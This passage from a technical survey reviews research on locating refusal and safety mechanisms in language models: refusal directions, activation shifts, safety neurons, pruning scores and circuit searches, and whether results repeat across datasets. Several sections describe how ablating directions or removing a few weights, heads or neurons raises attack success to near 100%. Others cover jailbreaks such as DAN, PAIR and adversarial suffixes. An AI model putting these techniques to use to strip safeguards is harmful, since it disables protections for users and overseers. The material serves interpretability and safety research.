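$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because a negative weight would push against refusal. The search adjusts the $b_i$ until vectors sampled from anywhere in the cone control refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions increased. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller Qwen models did.

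Addition tests are weak evidence for a cone because they could succeed even if the model had a single true refusal direction. Five directions at right angles to one another can each have a cosine of 0.45 with that direction, and adding any of them would then push the model toward refusal. The results of removal tests are harder to explain with a single direction. Removing one of the five would leave about 80% of each activation's component along the true direction, so refusal should largely survive.

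Even directions at right angles need not be independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, yet removing either one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their output from the altered stream. They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $\ell$ considered,

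$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)},\lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big)$$

and the same holds with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exchanged. Here $\tilde{x}_{-\mu}$ is the stream after the removal of $\mu$. The search found several directions that roughly met this standard and still controlled refusal, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the difference in means.

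This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but gradient descent could also find directions that the model never uses on its own. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues appended text to harmful requests and optimized it to suppress one of the independent directions. This overcame refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text input can at least affect that direction. However, they trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference in means. Different targets might reveal other mechanisms. Pan and colleagues (2025) also found several independent directions by studying how safety fine-tuning shifts activations.

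### Recognizing harm and refusing

Most of these contrasts compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so they can't distinguish recognizing harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds a direction for each. Adding the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal classification of the instruction as harmful or harmless. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may refuse a request that it internally classifies as harmless.

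The harmfulness signal appears mainly at the last token of the request, and the refusal signal at the template tokens after it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) therefore takes its refusal directions from the template. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that, after benign fine-tuning, probes at the end of the request still detected harm in models that had stopped refusing. A researcher who moves the measurement by one or two tokens may therefore be locating a different part of safety.

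Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, can also leave one signal active without the other. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals while models read such prompts. A role-play attack called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, turned the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal was active. Both attacks can succeed, so an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

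Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, make the choice of token even harder. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four of these models. They generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt, so the decision to refuse or comply forms partly during the reasoning. In one model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

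They then contrasted refused prompts with answered ones to compute refusal directions, either from the end of the prompt or from the whole chain of thought. Removing the direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models is harder to separate from their other abilities with a single direction.

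### How closely do activation estimates agree?

Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Refusal directions computed from different data have much higher cosines with each other, but they are not identical.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of noncompliance. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others had nothing to do with harm, such as incomplete questions or requests for something the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Ten of the eleven directions came from subtracting the same average activation on harmless prompts, which tends to raise the cosines, but noise from using only 32 prompts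 per group tends to lower them.

Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. This is less surprising given the geometry. If eleven directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so adding any of them moves the residual stream a long way in a shared direction.

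When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to a topic or style.

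Some of the low cosines could arise because the prompts differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for topic with 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set contained one request that models refuse for safety, one that they refuse because they lack the knowledge, and an answerable version of both. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar, their cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

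Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show whether probes transfer better one way than the other. Son and colleagues found that probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The direction from safety prompts apparently contains much of what refusals have in common, and so is only partly about safety.

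Changing the method can change the resulting direction as much as changing the data does. In informal experiments, the cosine between a difference-in-means direction and a probe direction was as low as 0.3. Probes trained from different random seeds also gave different directions, possibly because some had only about 120 training examples.

Such disagreement may matter little for control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven prompt formats for extracting directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat, over 36 behaviors and personality traits. The formats gave clearly different directions that worked about equally well. Control was more reliable when the individual training pairs pointed the same way. By the same logic, a subspace from weight differences could miss one refusal direction and still contain another that controls refusal just as well.

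### Comparing activations before and after alignment

An activation shift compares the base and aligned models on the same prompts, so it is a closer counterpart to the alignment update than a refusal direction, which compares two groups of prompts in one model. The shift includes the combined effect of the weight changes in all earlier layers on those prompts. Researchers subtract the base model's stream vector from the aligned model's for each prompt, collect the differences as the columns of a matrix, and apply singular value decomposition.

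*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) points out a flaw in the usual way of comparing an aligned model's activations with its base model's. The aligned model reads each prompt inside its chat template, while the base model reads plain text, so the difference in activations includes the effect of the template as well as the effect of alignment. The simplest correction is to give both models the same template.

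This correction makes the shift appear less complex. Nakamura measured effective rank, the number of singular directions needed to account for 95% of the squared shift, on 200 harmful prompts. When both models used the template, the rank fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The leading direction still had little in common with the refusal direction, because alignment also shifts activations on harmless prompts and this common shift dominates the matrix.

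The remedy is a difference in differences, which subtracts the average shift on harmless prompts from the shift on harmful ones. Here is the subtraction for a made-up stream with two dimensions, where both models read the same template:

| Mean activation | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | (13, 6) | (12, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Base model | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
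| Aligned minus base | (12, 3) | (10, 0) | **(2, 3)** |

The refusal direction is (1, 5), from the top row. The shift on harmful prompts, (12, 3), has a cosine of only 0.43 with it, because most of that shift also occurs on harmless prompts. Subtracting the harmless shift, (10, 0), leaves (2, 3), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the refusal direction.

All three models Nakamura tested showed the same pattern. The values are averages over layers, and the cosines compare each matrix's leading direction with the refusal direction.

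| Model | Rank, formats differ | Rank, same template | Cosine, formats differ | Cosine, same template | Cosine, difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Some of the agreement in the last column is built in. As the made-up example shows, one can reach the bottom right corner along the bottom row or down the right-hand column:

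$$(\bar h^{\text{aligned}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmful}}) - (\bar h^{\text{aligned}}_{\text{harmless}} - \bar h^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmless}}) = r_{\text{aligned}} - r_{\text{base}}$$

The average difference in differences is the aligned model's refusal direction minus the same contrast in the base model. If the base model's contrast were zero, the two would match perfectly by definition, so the cosines don't independently confirm that activation shifts and refusal directions locate the same thing. They do measure how closely the change in the contrast during alignment lines up with the final refusal direction. The two largely lined up in Llama and Gemma, and less so in Qwen. This is compatible with a refusal direction that predates alignment, since alignment could have strengthened a contrast that the base model already had.

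When Nakamura subtracted the average shift before the decomposition, the rank rose to between 76 and 80 in all three models, so the low ranks came mostly from one shift common to all the prompts. A low rank also doesn't show that a matrix captures safety, because in Llama and Gemma, matrices for unrelated contrasts, such as English versus French, had ranks only about two to three times as high. Ponkshe and colleagues use activations in another way to examine the same doubt about weight subspaces.

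Nakamura also tested whether the leading directions of the template-matched shift affect refusal. Removing the top three from the middle layers reduced refusals from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or higher. In Gemma, removing the top direction alone was enough, despite its modest cosine similarity with the refusal direction. These figures come from counting refusal keywords, and an AI judge checked that method only on Llama's answers, so the removal may have damaged Gemma's answers more generally.

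In Llama, removing only the top direction lowered refusals to 84%, while removing only the second left them at 99%. As with weight differences, a direction's singular value can be a poor predictor of its effect on refusal.

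## How is safety located in neurons and single parameters, and is the result repeatable?

Scoring methods produce a list of components, while the other two approaches produce directions. The lists are hard to compare because researchers use the word "neuron" for units of very different sizes. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single entry of a weight matrix. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, uses it for a single intermediate value inside an MLP. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole row or column of a weight matrix.

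### Scores for single weights

Wei and colleagues used two scores from pruning, which normally shrinks a network by deleting the weights that matter least on a sample of text. They looked instead for the weights that matter most, using Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of 420 harmful instructions as their sample.

SNIP estimates how much worse the model would predict these refusals if a given weight were zero:

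$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big|W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log probability of the refusal given the request. Its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The score is the absolute value of this product, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

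Wanda needs no gradient:

$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of the layer's $j$-th input at every token of the refusals. The score measures how much the layer's output depends on the weight, whether or not that output affects the answer.

Wanda and SNIP can rank weights differently. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 10, while another is 2 and its input has a norm of 1. Wanda scores them 5 and 2. If their loss gradients are 0.1 and 0.4, SNIP scores them 0.05 and 0.8, which reverses the order.

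SNIP also depends on activations, although its formula hides this. For a linear layer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,x_{j,t}$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the layer's $j$-th input at token $t$ and $\delta_{i,t}$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's $i$-th output there. SNIP therefore combines the same ingredients as Wanda, the weight and its input, with the effect on the refusal.

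### A low-rank score that uses the inputs

Wei and colleagues also looked for important directions, using a method they call ActSVD. They multiply a layer's weight matrix by its inputs on the refusals and apply singular value decomposition to the result:

$$WX \approx USV^{\top}, \qquad \widehat{W} = UU^{\top}W$$

If $U$ holds the top $r$ left singular vectors, $\widehat{W}$ is the rank-$r$ matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs on these refusals.

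The ranking of directions therefore depends on which inputs occur. For the small matrix used earlier, with singular values 5 and 1, the harmful input (0.1, 2) gives the output (−1.3, 1.6). If this were the only input, ActSVD's top direction would point the same way as that output. This is close to the matrix's weaker output direction (cosine 0.97), which a decomposition of the weights would rank last.

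ActSVD decomposes the aligned model's whole weight matrix rather than the alignment update, so it needs no base model, but it also includes everything the model uses to write a refusal, such as grammar.

### Switching neurons off

Zhao and colleagues' method, which later work calls SafeNeuron, scores a neuron $N$ by how far the model's internal state moves when the neuron is off:

$$s(N,x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2$$

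Here $h(x)$ is the state after the neuron's layer when the model processes the harmful request $x$, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the same state with the neuron's parameters set to zero. A safety neuron is one whose score exceeds a threshold for every request in the set.

Switching off every neuron one at a time would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues derived shortcuts. An MLP neuron with activation $a_j$ and write vector $w_j$ adds $a_jw_j$ to the layer's output, so its score at a single token is $|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$. For attention, the shortcut estimates how much the attention pattern would change without one coordinate of the query and key vectors.

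The MLP shortcut is closely related to Wanda. Squaring the Wanda scores of all the weights in neuron $j$'s write vector and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i \big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)^2 = \lVert w_j\rVert_2^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$$

which is the square of the same product, activation size times write-vector length, taken over many tokens. In the down matrix, the two methods therefore differ mainly in the size of the unit and in the text, since Wanda uses the tokens of refusals and SafeNeuron uses harmful requests.

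The SafeNeuron score does not measure refusal, so a neuron that responds strongly to any English sentence, including harmful requests, can qualify as a safety neuron. Showing that the selected neurons matter for safety requires a separate test.

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on three chat models. They switched off about 0.5% of the neurons and compared the result with the result of switching off the same number at random. The scores below are averages over three sets of harmful requests and two tests of general ability.

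| Model | Harmful answers: original → random neurons off | Harmful answers: safety neurons off | General ability: original → safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% → 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% → 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% → 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% → 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% → 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% → 50.3% |

Harmful answers were identified by keyword matching, so the figures may overstate the harm. But the difference from random neurons is large, and the models kept most of their general ability, so the selected neurons clearly matter for refusal. Random neurons are still a weak comparison, and a stricter control would switch off neurons that respond just as strongly to harmless requests.

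Setting a neuron to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that handle images and text, therefore replaces a neuron's activation with its mean. A probe first selects roughly a thousand candidates. The study then measures how much each replacement lowers the probability of refusal and compares the drop with that from 300 control neurons outside the candidate pool, correcting for the number of tests. It repeats the procedure after each round to find backup neurons that take over when others are disabled, which a single round would miss.

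### Comparing neurons before and after alignment

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the same model. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations, and then trained each further on pairs of more and less harmful answers. Both versions read the same prompts, followed by the answers of the version without safety training. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions:

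$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\big)^2}$$

where $T$ is the total number of answer tokens.

This is an activation shift measured in individual neurons rather than in the residual stream. It doesn't subtract the shift on harmless prompts, so it can also pick up changes unrelated to harm, as Nakamura found for shifts in the residual stream.

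The score also depends on the weight change. Chen and colleagues used a training method that learns a multiplier for each MLP activation and leaves the weight matrices unchanged. If safety training raises a neuron's multiplier from 1 to 1.2, its activation changes by 20% even if its inputs stay the same. Chen and colleagues chose this method so that each neuron would keep its meaning, and they don't know how the results would change under full fine-tuning, which developers often use.

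To test the neurons, Chen and colleagues ran both versions together while generating an answer. Before each new token, they copied the activations of the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained version into the other. These were 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. In Llama-2, this lowered the average harm score from −2.4 to −12.0, close to the safety-trained version's −11.8 (lower is safer). Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

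However, the safety-trained version computes those activations with all its neurons. The copied neurons may only pass on a decision made elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that 20,000 neurons are enough to recognize a harmful request.

The neurons' write vectors reveal little about their function. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top neurons in Llama-2 promote, they found conjunctions, closing brackets and words related to food, but nothing related to safety. Comparing write vectors with a refusal direction is a different test, because a vector can affect refusal in later layers without directly promoting refusal words.

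### How independent are the scores?

The main ingredients of the five scores overlap with those of the other two approaches:

| Score | Unit | From the weights | From the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | Size of the weight | Inputs on refusals, through the gradient |
| Wanda | Single weight | Size of the weight | Size of the inputs on refusals |
| ActSVD | Output direction | Whole weight matrix | Inputs on refusals |
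| Change score | MLP neuron | Trained multipliers, indirectly | Difference between two versions of a model |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | Length of the write vector, for MLP neurons | Activation on harmful requests |

None of the scores provides evidence independent of both the we
 and activation analyses. If the neurons with high change scores write along the main directions of an activation shift, some of that agreement is expected, because both are computed from the same difference in activations. Similarly, Wanda could favor the same directions as an analysis of the weights simply because large weights count more in both. The scores still add information about which components are involved, and most of them use the aligned model's full weights, which include what it learned before alignment.

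The methods also locate safety in different parts of the model. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama-2's safety neurons in attention modules. Switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers nearly eliminated refusal in Llama-2 and Mistral, while Llama-3 required switching off those in the first 16. Chen and colleagues looked only at MLPs, so they could not have found safety neurons in attention modules. Wei and colleagues compared the weights that matter for safety with those that matter for ordinary tasks, and found less overlap in MLPs than in attention modules. This would make MLPs the better place to look for weights specific to safety. The results are compatible, because attention modules may contain more of the neurons that respond to harmful requests while MLPs contain more that respond only to them.

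### Removing what ordinary tasks also need

A refusal requires the model to understand a request and write a grammatical sentence, so a weight can score high on refusals because it supports general language ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model lost its safety completely, and its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. Removing only the top ActSVD direction, out of 4,096, lowered accuracy to 38%.

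They therefore scored the same weights again on ordinary instructions and answers, and subtracted the ones that were important there:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

$S^{\text{safety}}(q)$ contains the top $q$% of weights on refusals, and $S^{\text{utility}}(p)$ contains the top $p$% on ordinary answers. For example, if the top safety weights are numbers 1 to 5 and the top utility weights are numbers 4 to 8, removing the utility weights from the safety set leaves 1, 2 and 3.

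Directions can't be crossed off a list in this way, because a safety direction may lie partly inside the utility subspace. For ActSVD, Wei and colleagues removed that part by projection:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W$$

The projector $\Pi^{s}$ keeps the output directions that matter most for refusals, and $I - \Pi^{u}$ removes any component along the main utility directions. Subtracting $\Delta W$ from $W$ then removes what remains after both projections.

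Both versions worked much better than deleting the top scorers. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights after subtraction raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. For the low-rank version, Wei and colleagues removed the top six safety directions after projecting out the top 96 utility directions. The attack success rate was then 71% in normal use and 97% with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimized to overcome refusal. Accuracy was still 58%.

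These results are good evidence that a small part of Llama-2-Chat is necessary for refusal and much less important for the six tasks. The 3% figure is less informative because Wei and colleagues tried many values of $p$ and $q$ and reported those that best combined high attack success with high accuracy. Other sets of weights might do equally well. Wei and colleagues also define utility by one instruction dataset, so the remaining weights may matter for abilities that neither the dataset nor the six tasks cover.

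Wei and colleagues also compared this approach with probes on single attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. Probes on more than half the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But at the same level of general accuracy, removing the heads with the most accurate probes increased attack success less than removing weights by set difference. Information about harm apparently exists in far more places than refusal depends on.

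Chen and colleagues saw a similar overlap with helpfulness. They computed change scores for one model trained to be harmless and another trained to be helpful, and around 15,000 of the top 20,000 neurons were the same in both. In Llama-2, two random sets of 20,000 neurons would share about 1,100.

### Learning which parts to remove

*SafeSeek*, by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), replaces the scoring formula with a search. It attaches a switch to every unit, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron, and uses gradient descent to learn which switches should be on. The general form of the objective is

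$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y|x;G)\,\Vert\,p(y|x;G_m)\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_u m_u, \qquad m_u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u)$$

$G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the model with switches $m_u$. The first term measures how much the switches change the model's predictions, and the second penalizes every unit that stays on. Gradient descent needs values that change smoothly, but each unit must end up either on or off. SafeSeek therefore rounds each switch to 0 or 1 when it runs the model and ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

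To locate safety, Yu and colleagues learn two sets of switches together. The first is meant to select a small circuit that refuses harmful requests, and the second to leave a large remainder that complies with them but keeps the model's other abilities. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two.

The study used only 100 training examples and found that removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a separate test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. In Qwen3-8B, attack success rose from 0.3% to 99.2%, and the MMLU score fell by only about two points.

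The AgentHarm result is more convincing than the result of the first test, because the search optimized the switches to produce compliance on requests like those in the first test. Such a search, like gradient descent for refusal directions, could find a way to break refusal that reveals little about how the model normally refuses.

Yu and colleagues also ran the small circuit without the rest of the model. In Llama-3.1, the circuit consisted of 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and its attack success rate was 0%. They conclude that the circuit is sufficient for safe behavior. But a damaged model that produces nonsense would also have an attack success rate of 0%. This happened in another of their experiments, on hidden triggers planted in a model, where leaving out the rounding step made the model collapse.

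The two results from Llama-3.1 also involve mostly different heads. The circuit contains 0.32% of the heads and the set whose removal ended refusal contains 3.03%, so at most about a tenth of the larger set can belong to the circuit.

The result also depends on which units the search can remove. When it could remove only neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised attack success to 96.1%. When it could remove only attention heads, removing 8.89% of them raised it to 60.2%. A researcher who allowed only neurons would conclude that safety depends on a few neurons and miss that it also depends on attention heads, which a search over both would show.

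### Do different datasets lead to the same region?

In February 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether four families of methods each find the same region when given different sets of harmful prompts, a requirement of their own. They treated SNIP and Wanda as one family and SafeNeuron as another.

NLSR, a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, trains a LoRA update on safe answers, strengthens it by extrapolation, reduces its rank, and keeps the 20% of entries with the largest values in each of the two LoRA matrices. It therefore uses a weight change to locate safety, even though it produces a list of parameters.

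SafeLayer selects a block of consecutive layers by finding where activations on harmful and harmless questions begin to diverge. It then adjusts the edges of the block by scaling layers up or down and counting how many harmless questions the model refuses.

For each method, Li and colleagues used the dataset from the original work and sampled nine more of the same size from public collections of harmful questions. Each dataset covered several kinds of harm. The datasets had 128 examples each for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The models were mostly Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

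They measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of items found with every dataset divided by the number found with at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\dots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\dots\cup S_9|}$$

A value of 1 would mean that all ten datasets led to exactly the same region. Of the three methods that select parameters or neurons, Wanda was the most consistent, at 0.55 to 0.72 across models and thresholds. SNIP scored 0.28 to 0.46. NLSR scored only 0.01 on Mistral-7B, and its other values were between 0.28 and 0.72.

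Li and colleagues then used each method to find a utility region from ordinary instructions. When they removed that region from all ten safety regions, the overlap fell sharply. In the table, SNIP and Wanda use the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility. The last column, explained below, is derived from the two IoU values.

| Method | Model | IoU across ten datasets | IoU after removing utility items | Minimum share of common items that are also utility items |
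|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 0.18 | 46% |
| Wanda | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57 | 0.27 | 72% |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 | 88% |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 | 83% |
| SafeNeuron | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 85% |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 | 82% |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 86% |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | – |
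| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 | 88% |

### How strict is a ten-way overlap?

Adding a dataset can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so IoU never rises as the number of datasets grows. Suppose ten datasets each yield a region of 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten regions and 20 are unique to that region. Any two regions then share 80 weights out of 120, an IoU of 0.67. For all ten, the intersection is still 80 but the union is 280, so the IoU is 0.29.

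That happens to be SNIP's result for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the same value could also come from much weaker agreement. If $c$ is the share of each region that is common to all ten, every other weight belongs to between one and nine regions. In units of one region's size, the union therefore lies between

$$c + \tfrac{10}{9}(1-c) \quad\text{and}\quad c + 10(1-c)$$

If $c$ divided by the union is 0.29, the common share is between 31% and 80%, so we can't conclude from the low ratio alone that the ten regions are mostly different. For NLSR on Mistral, by contrast, the common share is at most 9%.

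The chance level is far lower. If each of $n$ regions were a random selection of a fraction $q$ of the weights, the expected IoU would be approximately

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{q^n}{1-(1-q)^n}$$

| Share selected | Chance IoU, two regions | Chance IoU, ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 9% | 0.047 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20% | 0.111 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even the NLSR result of 0.01 is tens of thousands of times the chance level for ten regions.

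Overlap above chance is easy to get, though, because the scores depend partly on factors that stay the same across datasets. Wanda multiplies every input by the same weights, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the text is about. Its regions would overlap well above chance even if one dataset contained harmful requests and another contained recipes. This may explain why Wanda appears more repeatable than SNIP, whose gradient depends more heavily on the particular answers.

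NLSR has the opposite problem. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

Two training runs could therefore produce the same update from LoRA matrices with quite different entries. Li and colleagues interpret the value of 0.01 as evidence of strong dependence on the dataset, but the value could be low partly because the same update can be factored in different ways. Comparing the products of the matrices would separate the two explanations.

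### What remains after subtraction

The utility results are more telling than the first set of IoU values. Call the IoU before subtraction $I$ and the IoU afterward $J$. Li and colleagues removed the same utility region from every safety region, so at least the fraction

$$\frac{I-J}{I(1-J)}$$

of the common items must have been in the utility region. The minimum applies when subtraction removes nothing else. If it also removes items that only some safety regions contain, the union shrinks further, and even more of the common items must have gone to reach the same $J$.

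For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing utility neurons lowered the IoU from 0.62 to 0.16, so at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten regions were also utility neurons. The most repeatable part of the region therefore consisted mostly of neurons that ordinary instructions also use. This fits SafeNeuron's method, because a neuron that responds to everything will pass its test with any dataset. The result is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that switching the neurons off damages refusal much more than general ability, because a neuron can respond strongly to ordinary text without being essential for processing it.

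Some agreement remained after subtraction. SNIP's IoU of 0.18, for example, is still far above chance. There may be a smaller set of safety-specific weights that the method finds repeatedly, and many others that it finds only with some datasets.

### Which changes in the data matter?

Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap would stabilize. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtracting utility neurons, adding the last of the nine new datasets lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which suggested that the region had nearly converged. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. The nine new datasets came from one collection and were nearly identical in meaning, while the original came from another source and differed slightly. Testing a method on several samples from the same collection can therefore make its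 result look more stable than it is.

Another test used datasets that each contained only one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings led to more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat were not statistically significant, since five datasets provide only ten pairs. The correlations for SafeNeuron were weak, between 0.12 and 0.28.

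Language affects the result as well. Zhao and colleagues located safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and typically less than 30% of one language's safety neurons also appeared in another's. For two sets of equal size, 30% corresponds to an IoU of 0.18. Zhao and colleagues concluded that safety does not transfer between languages, but *Who Transfers Safety?* shows that a small shared set can still matter. Suppressing the neurons that high-resource languages share with others made the model less safe in several of those other languages at once.

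Chen and colleagues' method appears much more stable, though on a different test. When they retrained their models with five random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This rules out randomness in training as a major problem, but it doesn't show what would happen with different harmful prompts, and Li and colleagues did not include the change score in their test. SafeSeek appeared a month after that test, so its circuits haven't been compared in that way either.

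### The layer method

SafeLayer gave a mixed result. Li and colleagues reproduced its first stage with all ten datasets, finding each time that activations on harmful and harmless questions began to diverge at about the same middle layers. The finding about where the model distinguishes the two kinds of question is therefore repeatable, but it doesn't show that those layers produce refusals.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage of SafeLayer, which is supposed to find the exact edges of the block of layers. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they tried both keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, whose verdicts agreed closely with a human's. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. The upper edge also varied with the set of harmless questions used. In Llama-2, for instance, refusals peaked when the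 scaled block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the set. They therefore reported no IoU for SafeLayer.

### Can an unstable region still be useful?

Li and colleagues say their results assess the methods' consistency and do not refute the methods' effectiveness in particular settings. Switching off the neurons that SafeNeuron selects undermines refusal, even if another dataset would have selected somewhat different ones. Published results conflict on the separate question of whether freezing a region during fine-tuning protects a model.

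They suggest that the regions may vary because safety depends on different components for different inputs, because the region has no sharp boundary, or because other neurons take over when some are frozen. They also tested only moderately sized models with mostly English data, and measured agreement only by counting identical items.

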